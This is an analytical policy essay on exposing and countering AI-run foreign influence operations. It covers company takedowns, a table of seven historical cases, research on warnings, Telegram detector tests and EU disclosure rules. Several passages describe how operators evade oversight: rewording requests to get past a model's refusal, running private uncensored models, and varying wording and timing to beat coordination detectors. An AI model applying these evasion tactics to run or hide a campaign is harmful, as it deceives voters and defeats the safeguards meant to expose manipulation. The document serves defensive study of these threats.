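Anthropic can no longer follow an operation directly once it goes live. It then depends on public sources, and it could not identify which channels published most of the Bangladeshi operator's stories. Anthropic sometimes depends on others to detect operations, too. It found the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had been following the radio station.

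Each company also sees only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform. They switch between AI models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had banned the year before. Sharing information helps, as when Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it that a banned operator was back.

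A ban often only interrupts an operation. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Others got around refusals by rewording their requests, as the Malaysian platform's builders did when Claude identified a forged dossier as political defamation.

None of these safeguards applies to an operator who downloads a model and runs it on private machines. Nobody outside sees the requests, there is no account to ban, and the operator can retrain the model to refuse nothing. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, the major Russian network of sham news sites tied to John Mark Dougan, was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. If GoLaxy runs DeepSeek's models, which are also free to download, on its own servers, no American company would have any record of it either.

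The best downloadable models lag behind the best commercial ones, but rewriting a news story doesn't require the best model. Persuasion may be more demanding. It is not known how well a downloadable model would do in an experiment like Hackenburg's, or how many operators have moved to private machines. The companies' reports may therefore give too much weight to careless operators, who use a hosted service and describe their employers to it. The reports also leave out ordinary failures, since Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases. The two biases probably partly offset each other, but there is no way to tell which is stronger.

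Investigators can still find an operation that uses private models if it needs websites, payments or a newspaper. VIGINUM traced CopyCop's sites through their registration and hosting, without seeing any requests to an AI model. But when an AI agent talks to someone on an encrypted messaging service, that person may be the only witness outside the operation.

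## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. EUvsDisinfo and VIGINUM share a row, as do the British and American covert replies.

| Case | What it judged | Standard of proof | Speed | Best evidence of effect | Main credibility cost | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Measures Working Group, 1981–92 | Content and source of forgeries and planted stories | Enough to convince an impartial panel | Four years for the AIDS story | Moscow disavowed the AIDS story | Small: one early press conference that TASS picked apart | Faded after 1988 |
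| Covert replies, from 1948 | Little in public; they spread their own messages | None that outsiders could check | Months for the vaccine campaign | None convincing | Hidden sponsorship, false claims about vaccines | Two ended; Pentagon work continues |
| EUvsDisinfo and VIGINUM, from 2015 | Claims (EUvsDisinfo); conduct and misleading claims (VIGINUM) | Published rebuttals; four legal conditions | 21 months for the Storm-1516 report | Operators stopped making mistakes that reports had described | Ministers' selective accusations | Both active; other states are copying VIGINUM |
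| Global Engagement Center, 2016–25 | Foreign sources, though some grantees rated American media | Public sources, weak supervision | Mostly long reports, some early warnings | Foreign and American officials found its work useful | Grants to groups that rated American media | Expired in 2024; successor closed in 2025 |
| American election warnings, 2016–24 | Mainly source | Agreement among agencies, little published | Almost four months in 2016, about a day in 2024 | No sign that Russia's exposed 2020 effort changed votes | Vague warnings before the laptop story | Offices closed or cut from 2025 |
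| Romania, 2024 | A candidate's campaign, its money and its possible foreign source | Declassified notes without the underlying data | Twelve days | Stopped the run-off, but the nationalist vote did not fall | Saw a Russian method in a governing party's campaign | New election in 2025 |
| American midterms, 2026 | Content and source, by journalists and private researchers | Interview with the real former pupil, network analysis | About a day | X suspended the account after 850,000 views | Federal silence that critics could call partisan | Private groups did part of the agencies' former work |

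Moscow was the only operator in the table to drop a story, and it had a treaty and a threat over AIDS research to consider as well as the American report. Most of the other evidence concerns people and organizations that stand between an operator and its audience. X suspended an account, news outlets deleted articles, and Republicans in Bucks County told their own voters that a video was fake. These are real gains, but they are weak evidence of what readers believed. Only Levin, in a survey on the 2020 election, tested whether an exposed operation had changed votes. The survey found that it had not, but could not prove that exposure was the reason.

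Governments caused most of the damage to their own credibility. They hid their own names, paid groups they did not supervise, gave vague warnings, or acted before they could show their evidence. Foreign propaganda sometimes added to the damage, as it did for the Integrity Initiative.

### Research on exposure and disruption

Corrections usually reduce false beliefs. Of the 223 studies in the *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures*, 133 found that telling people about false material, or labelling it, had this effect. But only 6% of the studies measured what people did offline, and 2% what they did online. Two of the studies found that correcting politicians' false claims reduced belief in the claims without reducing support for the politicians. In another, people who watched fact-checking videos became better at judging headlines but kept sharing untrustworthy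 news on Twitter. A government that exposes a fake about a candidate may therefore correct voters' beliefs without changing how they vote.

The more forceful responses have much less research behind them, and Colley found that little had changed five years after that review. His own review, for NATO's communications centre, separates "tactical" disruption, which limits the spread of material, from "strategic" disruption, which targets the people who produce it.

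The evidence for tactical disruption is better, though much of it comes from the platforms. Facebook said in 2018 that demoting posts rated false by fact-checkers cut engagement with them by 80%. Platforms also reported more than 350 removals of coordinated campaigns between 2018 and 2021. Colley expects such removals to produce "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". Many of Doppelgänger's copied news sites were so basic that their makers may have expected to lose them, in which case each removal would have done the operation little harm.

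Strategic disruption is harder to judge, partly because governments have not always carried it out properly. The Social Design Agency, a Russian company under sanctions for its part in Doppelgänger, could still use hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland in 2026. Its survival is weak evidence that sanctions don't work, because nobody had fully enforced them. An American cyberattack took the Internet Research Agency offline during the 2018 congressional elections, but it is unclear how much disruption this caused. Colley adds that such a brief interruption may have conveyed weakness.

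He also warns against judging success by the amount of material removed, and compares this to American commanders in Vietnam who counted enemy dead while the South Vietnamese government lost legitimacy. This is a fair criticism of offices that advertise their removal figures. But legitimacy is much harder to measure than deleted accounts, and an office that stopped counting removals would have little evidence of its work to show a sceptical parliament.

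### The politics of naming a culprit

A government that knows who is behind an operation may still have reasons to keep quiet. *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution* (Hedling and Ördén, 2025) describes an "uncertainty loop". Officials cannot predict whether an accusation will deter a foreign state, reveal their own country's weakness, or inflame an argument at home. Once they decide, circumstances change and new risks appear. Governments respond by accusing publicly, deliberately holding back, or letting others make the accusation.

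In 2021, German officials held back from publicly blaming Russia for attacks on Annalena Baerbock, then the Green candidate for chancellor. Fake nude images and a false story about her past had circulated, and analysts linked them to Russia. Some German media were also writing about Baerbock in sexist terms, so accusing Russia would have become part of a domestic dispute. Hedling and Ördén think officials probably kept quiet to avoid making that dispute worse. In May 2024 Baerbock, by then foreign minister, publicly blamed Russian military hackers for interfering in German politics.

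During the COVID-19 pandemic, European governments facing protests over lockdowns left it largely to the EEAS to accuse Russia and China, which spared them from appearing to call their own protesters foreign dupes. EU DisinfoLab objected that the overwhelming majority of the false material came from inside the EU. Even a correct accusation can mislead if it makes a mostly domestic problem look foreign.

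The idea of a loop describes these choices well but is hard to test, since uncertainty can explain both an accusation and silence. Hedling and Ördén acknowledge that they can't establish causes. They also write that the Obama administration refrained from attribution during the 2016 campaign, which overlooks its statement of 7 October. Their general point still holds, because the fear of looking partisan did delay that statement. But a government can invoke the same fear to protect a president.

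### When warnings do harm

Warnings can make people less able to use good information. *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) describes a "tainted truth" effect. Several studies suggest that if officials or fact-checkers overstate a warning, people may reject accurate warnings later and become more distrustful in general. Readers who learn that a source is unreliable also tend to discount everything from it, including what is true. In one experiment in the Harvard collection, warning labels made people disbelieve both fake and real videos.

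*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off in three online survey experiments on fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The trade-off matters because people are already inclined to doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found that people were better at recognizing false news as false than at accepting true news as true.

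But a warning does not have to spread distrust. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Games and videos that prepare people for manipulation improved their ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. This may be because the lessons teach people what to look for, whereas ODNI's 2024 warning about divisive rhetoric was too vague to do so.

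Specific facts help in experiments on elections too. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) reports that people who were warned about false fraud claims and given information on election security had more confidence in results and believed less in fraud. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, credits the "novel facts" in the message. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes weaker results from a campaign among conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 election, which did not raise general confidence in elections or change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote. Unlike a survey experiment, whose participants have agreed to read the message, a campaign has to reach people who may ignore it or distrust whoever sent it.

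### How much is there to counter?

If foreign operations hardly affect anyone, governments are risking their credibility for little benefit. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarizes the argument of Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist who co-wrote the Harvard review, that direct exposure to foreign operations in the United States is tiny and that there is little direct evidence of effects. Shapiro also says foreign online operations peaked in 2018 and that by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones. The last claim looks too strong because the AI companies have since exposed Iranian and Emirati operations, though his definition may be narrower than theirs.

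Colley notes that almost a century of research on political communication also suggests such effects are usually limited. The academic article *Disinformation in international politics* argues that disinformation does not change a country's alliances or armaments, partly because governments are unsure whether to believe anything an adversary puts out. The two close decisions that worried Robert Gates in 1985 fit this argument, since both went in NATO's favor.

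*Mass media propaganda and social influence*, a blog post that reanalyses 82 earlier studies, finds that influence operations work but have small effects. Even an effect too small for a survey to detect might decide a close election. In Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes decided who would face Georgescu. But bad weather on polling day might also decide a close election. The possibility justifies modest spending on detection, but it doesn't justify cancelling a vote without evidence about that particular election.

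A better answer to the sceptics is that domestic figures repeat the propaganda. Shapiro himself says that if the operations are working in the United States, they must be working through some route other than direct exposure. Counts of direct exposure leave out people who read about AIDS in the *Sunday Express*, or who heard one of Storm-1516's stories from an American politician. If most of the effect comes this way, exposing an operation should do the most good when the warning reaches editors, candidates and party officials before they repeat a story. Such warnings also bring governments closer to domestic speech, where they are most likely to lose trust.

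The sceptical evidence also has gaps. Most of it comes from the United States and Europe, and Shapiro notes that almost nobody has studied operations in conflict settings. Exposure may be low partly because platforms remove fake accounts, and nobody has the data to separate that effect from other causes.

### Warning of the invasion of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments publicly disclosed intelligence about Russian plans. They were trying to pre-empt a war and the false justifications for it, which makes the disclosures a useful comparison with the seven cases. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, says President Biden made the decision himself. Biden wanted to deter the invasion, counter the disinformation Russia would use to justify it, unite NATO members behind Ukraine, and reassure the allies nearest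 Russia.

The disclosures failed to deter the invasion, but they worked better with allies. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, credits selected disclosures with helping to keep NATO together. The invasion itself must have done much to unite the alliance, and Jones relies on Western sources, which can't show how the disclosures affected Russian decisions. But officials who had seen the warnings had time to prepare, and Russia could not surprise them with its excuses.

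Even some allies doubted the warnings. French officials considered an invasion possible but unlikely because it would do Russia so much harm. Some observers also attribute their caution to the false case that the United States and Britain made for war in Iraq in 2003. Russia's attack proved the warnings right within weeks, but governments that expose influence operations rarely get such confirmation.

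The disclosures could also help Russia improve its security because, as Jones points out, each declassified report identifies a person or organization that American intelligence is watching. He expects such releases to continue but not to become routine. The Active Measures Working Group faced the same difficulty over the Olympics letters.

### Four explanations of success

Four features might explain why some responses went better than others: a narrow scope, evidence that outsiders can check, speed, and distance from domestic speech. A response can succeed against an operation and still damage the government body that carried it out, so each feature needs testing against both outcomes.

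A narrow scope helped the Active Measures Working Group, which stuck to falsehoods it could prove, and VIGINUM, whose four conditions give it an answer to critics. The Disinformation Governance Board, which had no clear limits, soon collapsed. But a narrow scope protects an office only while the people in power are willing to respect the limits. The Trump administration closed the Foreign Malign Influence Center even though its job was narrow. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign had a single target, yet it did more damage to its sponsor's reputation than many broader efforts. VIGINUM's conditions have not slowed Storm-1516.

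Whether the evidence could be checked seems to explain more of the cases. Checkable evidence made the AIDS report hard for Gorbachev to dismiss, and it lets doubters test VIGINUM's findings. Romania's notes lacked such evidence, which weakened the Court's ruling. Pamment and colleagues propose that investigators sort their evidence into technical traces, methods of operation, and political context. Investigators would then state how confident they are and how far a state was involved, from "state-encouraged" to "state-coordinated". Romania's intelligence service could have used this approach to report that it had good evidence of coordination on TikTok but almost none that a state was involved.

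Two cases suggest that evidence alone does not explain how well exposure works. In 2024 the Justice Department published Doppelgänger's internal planning documents, but the operation continued at about the same rate. Before the invasion of Ukraine, officials had to hide their sources but still helped prepare allies. Governments that share secrets with one another need less public proof than a court or a divided electorate does.

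Speed matters most when a single fake appears shortly before a vote. Bucks County officials answered a fake within hours, while the rebuttal of the Talarico video came after chatbots had begun repeating the accusation. Investigators have more time to respond to a long campaign. The Active Measures Working Group took four years over the AIDS story and got the clearest concession from an operator in any of the cases. Romania's Court moved quickly, but that made its decision harder to defend.

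Speed and proof conflict less if officials separate the question of whether a video is fake from the question of who made it. Bucks County could say the video was fake without knowing who had made it, and federal agencies named Russia the next day. The local Democratic chairman answered both questions at once and blamed Trump's supporters.

How far a body stayed from domestic speech best explains whether it became politicized. The Active Measures Working Group accused a foreign government, and both parties continued to tolerate it. The Integrity Initiative, the Global Engagement Center's grantees and the Election Integrity Partnership all dealt with citizens' speech, and opponents used this against the wider effort. Focusing on foreign activity does not fully prevent political attacks, however. Taiwan's laws target foreign political money and media ownership, but Colley notes that the opposition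 KMT still accuses the government of hypocrisy for acting against Chinese but not American influence.

Bucks County is the strongest exception. Its officials intervened in an argument about American ballots days before an American election, which is about as close to domestic politics as a response can get. They faced little partisan backlash, probably because the county's Republican committee had also rejected the video.

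## What the record implies for countering AI-run operations

In most of the seven cases, investigators started with something public that they could examine, such as a forged letter, a copied website or a staged video. AI lets operators get around this work by producing more messages, replacing them faster, fitting them to individual readers and delivering them in private conversations. Operators who run a downloaded model also keep AI companies from seeing their requests. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), which proposes rules for online media, points out that detection, attribution and response remain slow and costly by comparison, and concludes that no single measure will be enough.

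### Which lessons survive

Nobody can keep up with a high-volume operation by rebutting its messages one by one. The French advertising agency that Anthropic exposed had published at least 8,913 articles, which would take one fact-checker about five years at an hour each. But investigators could describe the whole network once, using its shared hosting and near-identical articles. VIGINUM works this way, and its analysts have more to compare when an operation publishes more. Rebutting single claims, as EUvsDisinfo does, still makes sense for the few stories that real news outlets or politicians repeat.

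A quick rebuttal still helps against a single fake released shortly before a vote, and it now also gives chatbots a reliable page to find. Taiwan's government has a rule, which The Cipher Brief calls the "222 policy", to respond with 200 words and two photos within two hours of detecting a falsehood. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre urged ministers to prepare an AI-specific strategy for countering disinformation during terrorist attacks and similar emergencies, according to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*.

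No press office can keep up with an operator whose software produces a new story as soon as someone refutes the last one. But operators change their methods less often than their stories, so slower work that documents those methods, such as VIGINUM's report on Storm-1516, keeps some of its value.

Tailoring arguments to individual readers makes public corrections less useful, because each correction answers an argument that most people never received. Lessons about manipulation methods apply more widely, and in experiments they helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news. Nobody knows whether they would help someone judge if a friendly stranger in a chat is trying to manipulate them.

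Investigators can't show the public a private conversation unless one of the people in it hands it over. The Active Measures Working Group faced a similar problem with forgeries sent to a single editor or ministry. It asked American posts abroad to collect them, and it briefed likely targets in person. An agency today could brief candidates' staff, exiles, editors and influencers, and give them somewhere to send suspicious conversations. This would miss the most convincing AI agents, because people don't report conversations that seem normal. A government could find more of them by reading citizens' private messages, but the evidence about such agents falls far short of justifying that intrusion.

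Operators who run their own models still need servers, phone numbers, accounts and money, and investigators can trace these, as VIGINUM did with the CopyCop sites. Tracing works less well against a small operation that uses a few stolen accounts and pays nobody.

### When size gives an operation away

Scale can help investigators find an operation, even when the operation produces too much content to rebut. Suppose they have a 1% chance of catching each fake account, independent of the others. Their chance of missing all *n* accounts is 0.99^*n*, so they have a 63% chance of catching at least one if there are 100 accounts, and a 99% chance if there are 500. That account can then lead them to others through a shared web host, payment or supplier of phone numbers.

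Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well detectors find AI-written campaigns. They took 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran, and added campaigns whose members they knew, without posting anything on Telegram itself. The planted channels pushed invented stories and wrote ordinary posts as cover. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means ranking every planted channel above every genuine one. A detector that compared wording scored 0.63 for a campaign of five channels and 0.86 or more for typical campaigns of ten, so the larger campaigns were easier to detect.

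The calculation assumes that the chance of catching each account stays at 1%. Investigators often catch accounts because they resemble one another, and AI can make them differ. In the Telegram test, a detector that looked for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than guessing when each channel reworded the message. A detector that looked for simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. If such variation cut the chance of catching each account from 1% to 0.01%, investigators would have only a 5% chance of catching even one of 500 accounts.

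The calculation also assumes that catching one account is independent of catching another. Varied agents may look like unconnected people, but if the same model writes for all of them under the same instructions, a detection method may work against all of them or none. Suppose a method has a one in ten chance of working against a particular operator, and catches 10% of the accounts when it works. The average chance of catching each account is still 1%. But the chance of catching at least one is about 10% whether there are 100 accounts or 500, because extra accounts don't help investigators whose method has failed. If the agents also share no hosting, payments or other traces, catching five of 500 wouldn't lead investigators to the other 495, which would carry on.

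A detector that compared the meaning of posts did better in the Telegram test. It found every campaign whose channels each pushed the story four times a day, including campaigns that mixed English and Russian. When the channels made only one vague post a day, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. An operator can therefore hide by posting less often and more vaguely, but this probably also limits what the operation can achieve.

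An internet outage can also expose many accounts at once if they secretly depend on the same network. *Disinformation diplomacy*, published by the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, described more than 1,300 X accounts that posed as young Scots who supported independence. Many of them fell silent when Iran's internet went down in June 2025, then resumed a few weeks later. By then people had viewed the accounts' posts more than 224 million times. AI agents running on rented servers in several countries would have kept posting through the outage.

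### The risk of accusing real people

A detector sensitive enough to find a quiet campaign will also flag real people. To catch eight of ten quiet planted channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to use a setting that wrongly flagged 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 30 channels. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels in the weeks of the Iran–Israel war. The groups were small, so these rates are rough, but a government that published either detector's list would seem to have taken a side.

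Genuine channels look coordinated when they relay the same news agencies. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral jokes and hashtags can have the same effect. People persuaded by a campaign also come to resemble its members. In a simulated version of Telegram, some of the channels a detector wrongly flagged had repeated the planted story. In Romania, most of the accounts TikTok examined for using a Georgescu campaign hashtag belonged to real volunteers.

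Even a very accurate detector produces many false accusations when fakes are rare. On a platform with a million genuine accounts and 1,000 fake ones, a detector that caught 80% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the genuine accounts would flag 800 fake accounts and 3,000 genuine ones. Nearly four in five accusations would be wrong, even though the 0.3% rate is as good as the best results in the Telegram test.

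Published accuracy figures for bot detectors may also be too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests overstate accuracy by comparing bots with randomly chosen users, rather than with genuine people who post just as often and are harder to tell apart from bots. Performance also varies by language. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) warns that gaps in training data weaken detection and fact-checking in Mali and Ethiopia, although the same gaps may also limit fully automated operations there.

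An agency should use a detector's results to decide where to look, and accuse someone only on separate evidence, such as payment or server records. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to provide a way to correct mistakes. Disclosure also alerts the operator, but without it a wrongly flagged citizen cannot object.

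### An agency with a legal test

France's VIGINUM is the best precedent for a government body, but its four conditions suit public campaigns better than private ones. It works from publicly accessible content, so it cannot see a private Telegram chat. The spread must be massive, and an agent that talks to 30 of an activist's friends would probably not meet that condition. The material must also make plainly inaccurate or misleading claims, but a persona could lie only about who it is. A government could cover some of these cases by treating a hidden foreign sponsor and a fake identity as the deception, much as the EU's concept of FIMI does.

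Wider criteria raise a free-speech objection because they give officials more room to call a citizen's opinion foreign. Keeping the requirement of foreign involvement partly answers this. Schroeder and colleagues also propose checking whether accounts are authentic and independent, so that nobody has to rule on what is true. Naming an operation can still discredit citizens who share its view, and AI agents that copy a community's slang and complaints make this worse. An agency can limit the harm by publishing details of the servers, payments and instructions behind an operation without naming people who merely repeated its message.

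Britain is still deciding what kind of body it wants. The Foreign Affairs Committee found that seven departments share responsibility and none leads. It recommended a National Counter Disinformation Centre, established by law and overseen by Parliament. In June 2026 the committee's chair told the Commons that a review by Philip Rycroft had recommended the same thing, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. The prime minister has since promised a centre. The committee also asked the Foreign Office for a public portal modelled on EUvsDisinfo. That would help readers, but it would require British officials to judge claims, which VIGINUM's design largely avoids.

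In *Designing for Resilience*, a paper for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA, Berk proposes that parliaments create such bodies at arm's length from the government. They would do research, train people and coordinate, while existing ministries handled the response. Distance from ministers would make accusations of partisanship harder to sustain, but a body without operational duties might struggle to get intelligence. Creating the body by law gives it little protection if the law has an expiry date, as the Global Engagement Center's did. Without one, opponents would have to win a vote to repeal the law.

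### Joint and outside findings

Evidence about AI-run operations will often be statistical, and few readers can check a statistic the way they could check a misplaced hyphen in a forged Ku Klux Klan letter. Readers will need experts who are independent of the accusing government and can repeat the analysis.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organizations and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and give approved researchers access to data. For serious cross-border cases, an impartial international body would investigate and publish findings that national regulators could use to justify penalties. Spain already has a more modest arrangement, which Berk describes. Since 2022 its government has run a forum of more than 100 academics, journalists, company staff and others that publishes a yearly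 report.

The record supports relying on outside bodies only if they publish their evidence and don't report Americans' posts to platforms. Private researchers attributed the Talarico video when federal agencies said nothing, and they published enough for others to follow their reasoning. The Election Integrity Partnership was also outside government, but critics treated it as an arm of the state because it reported Americans' posts to platforms. An observatory that did the same would face the same accusation, whoever funded it.

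Joint findings by governments make it harder to argue that one ruling party invented a threat. Britain signed a security partnership with the EU in May 2025 that covers foreign information manipulation, and made similar commitments in agreements with France and Germany that July. The Foreign Affairs Committee wants the government to hold the first UK–EU talks devoted to the subject. The United States, however, ended its agreements with European governments on the subject in September 2025. Joint findings take longer to agree, which is a serious drawback in the last week of a campaign. They also invite the complaint that foreigners are interfering, as when JD Vance said that Romania had acted under pressure from its neighbours.

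### Duties to report

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which operations to disclose. Requiring AI companies to report operations would at least make the record depend less on what each company finds notable, and it would cover companies that now publish nothing. The proposal by Schroeder and colleagues covers flagged accounts rather than AI companies' customers. They doubt platforms will report enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

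Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take systematic action against foreign interference, according to a summary of the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026). Such a duty to act encourages a nervous company to remove doubtful accounts, including genuine ones. On free-speech grounds, a duty to report is the better place to start, because it leaves posts in place and lets outsiders question the company's judgement.

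A harder objection is that requiring AI companies to report influence operations would give them a reason to search their customers' political conversations, and people tell chatbots things they would never post. Critics of the agreements between American officials and platforms would have good grounds to call this surveillance. A duty to report that applied only after a company had banned an operation under its own rules could answer much of the objection. The company would publish the operation's methods, scale and evidence without naming customers, and police would need a court order to get a name. This would inform the public, which is very different from White House staff privately pressing a platform to remove posts.

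A duty of this kind would still miss operators who run their own models, and it might lead a few more to do so. Company bans already give operators that incentive, so the duty would probably add little to it.

### Bots that disclose themselves

The EU has gone furthest with rules on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required anyone who provides an AI system that talks to people to design it so that they know it is AI. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the requirement to bots on social networks. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose whom it is acting for, which a covert operator wants to hide. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court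 of Justice can settle what the law means.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, and this has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026. Anyone using AI professionally must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

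A Russian intelligence service will ignore the disclosure and labelling duties in the EU's AI Act, and the Act leaves gaps that a more careful operator could use. Article 50 applies to providers of open-source AI systems, but not to someone who publishes only a model. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI does not apply when a person reviews and sends what the AI drafted, as a Chinese operator did when using Claude to write to Syrians in Arabic. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, as an operator's personas pretend to do, are exempt from labelling them. Platforms that only carry the content have no duty under the Act, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

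The rules matter more for commercial contractors with money and staff in Europe. They were written for work like the French agency's sites and comment accounts, and a regulator could now penalize an agency for missing labels without deciding whether its articles were true. Anyone may file a complaint. Even when a foreign state is responsible, officials can cite an undisclosed bot as a violation, whatever opinions it posts.

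Disclosure rules can put dissidents at risk, because anonymity protects people who criticize dangerous governments. The duty to say "I am an AI" does not threaten them, since it reveals nothing about the person behind the software. But the Commission also advises that an agent should name whoever it acts for, which might expose an exile who used one to run an anonymous account. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring the name only when the agent acts for a business, party or government. Requiring every user to prove that they are human would be worse. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online lack identity documents, that biometric checks endanger privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They prefer systems that check a person once and then let them post anonymously.

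### Action against operators

The British government has exposed and sanctioned 38 organizations and people for Russian information warfare since October 2024, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee. It has concentrated on Russian operations in Europe because the Foreign Office lacks the money to do more. AI may make sanctions on a contractor less disruptive, because a few people with software can now do work that once needed a large staff, and a small team is easier to replace.

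Suppliers of fake accounts may be better targets, because a model can write biographies for the accounts but cannot produce the working phone numbers needed to register them. Schroeder and colleagues propose acting against the private market in fake accounts and engagement, and ending advertising payments for content that AI swarms spread. European police have already shut down one such service, run by ordinary cybercriminals. Action against these sellers raises few free-speech problems because it punishes fraud. Sanctions on commentators raise more, so governments should reserve them for people who took hidden payments or ran false identities, and should let those people challenge the decision in court.

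### Governments answering with AI

Monitoring is the least controversial use of AI by governments. Britain's Foreign Office told the committee that it uses its own and commercial AI tools to follow false stories across languages and platforms. The committee wants a "sandbox" in which departments, intelligence agencies and foreign partners could test more such tools. Monitoring also carries a risk of false accusation, especially if officials never publish how often the tools are wrong.

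Using AI to reply is more dangerous. *Governing the Machine* (2026), from the British think tank the Henry Jackson Society, recommends AI fact-checking under human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues would allow governments to use AI agents against a confirmed campaign, only with clear labels, public criteria and independent oversight. They call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They also warn that agents replying in bulk could drown out the people they were meant to protect.

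The evidence suggests that a government's agents don't need false identities to compete. In the experiment on basic income, one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinion far more than eight weeks of hidden argument. The participants had volunteered, whereas a state chatbot would have to attract its own users. But the Pentagon's fake personas attracted few followers and damaged its credibility once exposed, so secrecy offers little benefit to justify that risk.

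An official chatbot that argued for the government's tax policy would be unacceptable even if the government ran it openly, because it would be a campaign tool funded by the government's opponents as well as its supporters. A safer chatbot would answer factual questions from people who choose to ask, such as how officials count postal votes or which accounts a published investigation named. A person would need to approve its answers about new allegations, because commercial systems repeated the false accusation against Talarico within a day. An official system that did the same would add the government's authority to the lie.
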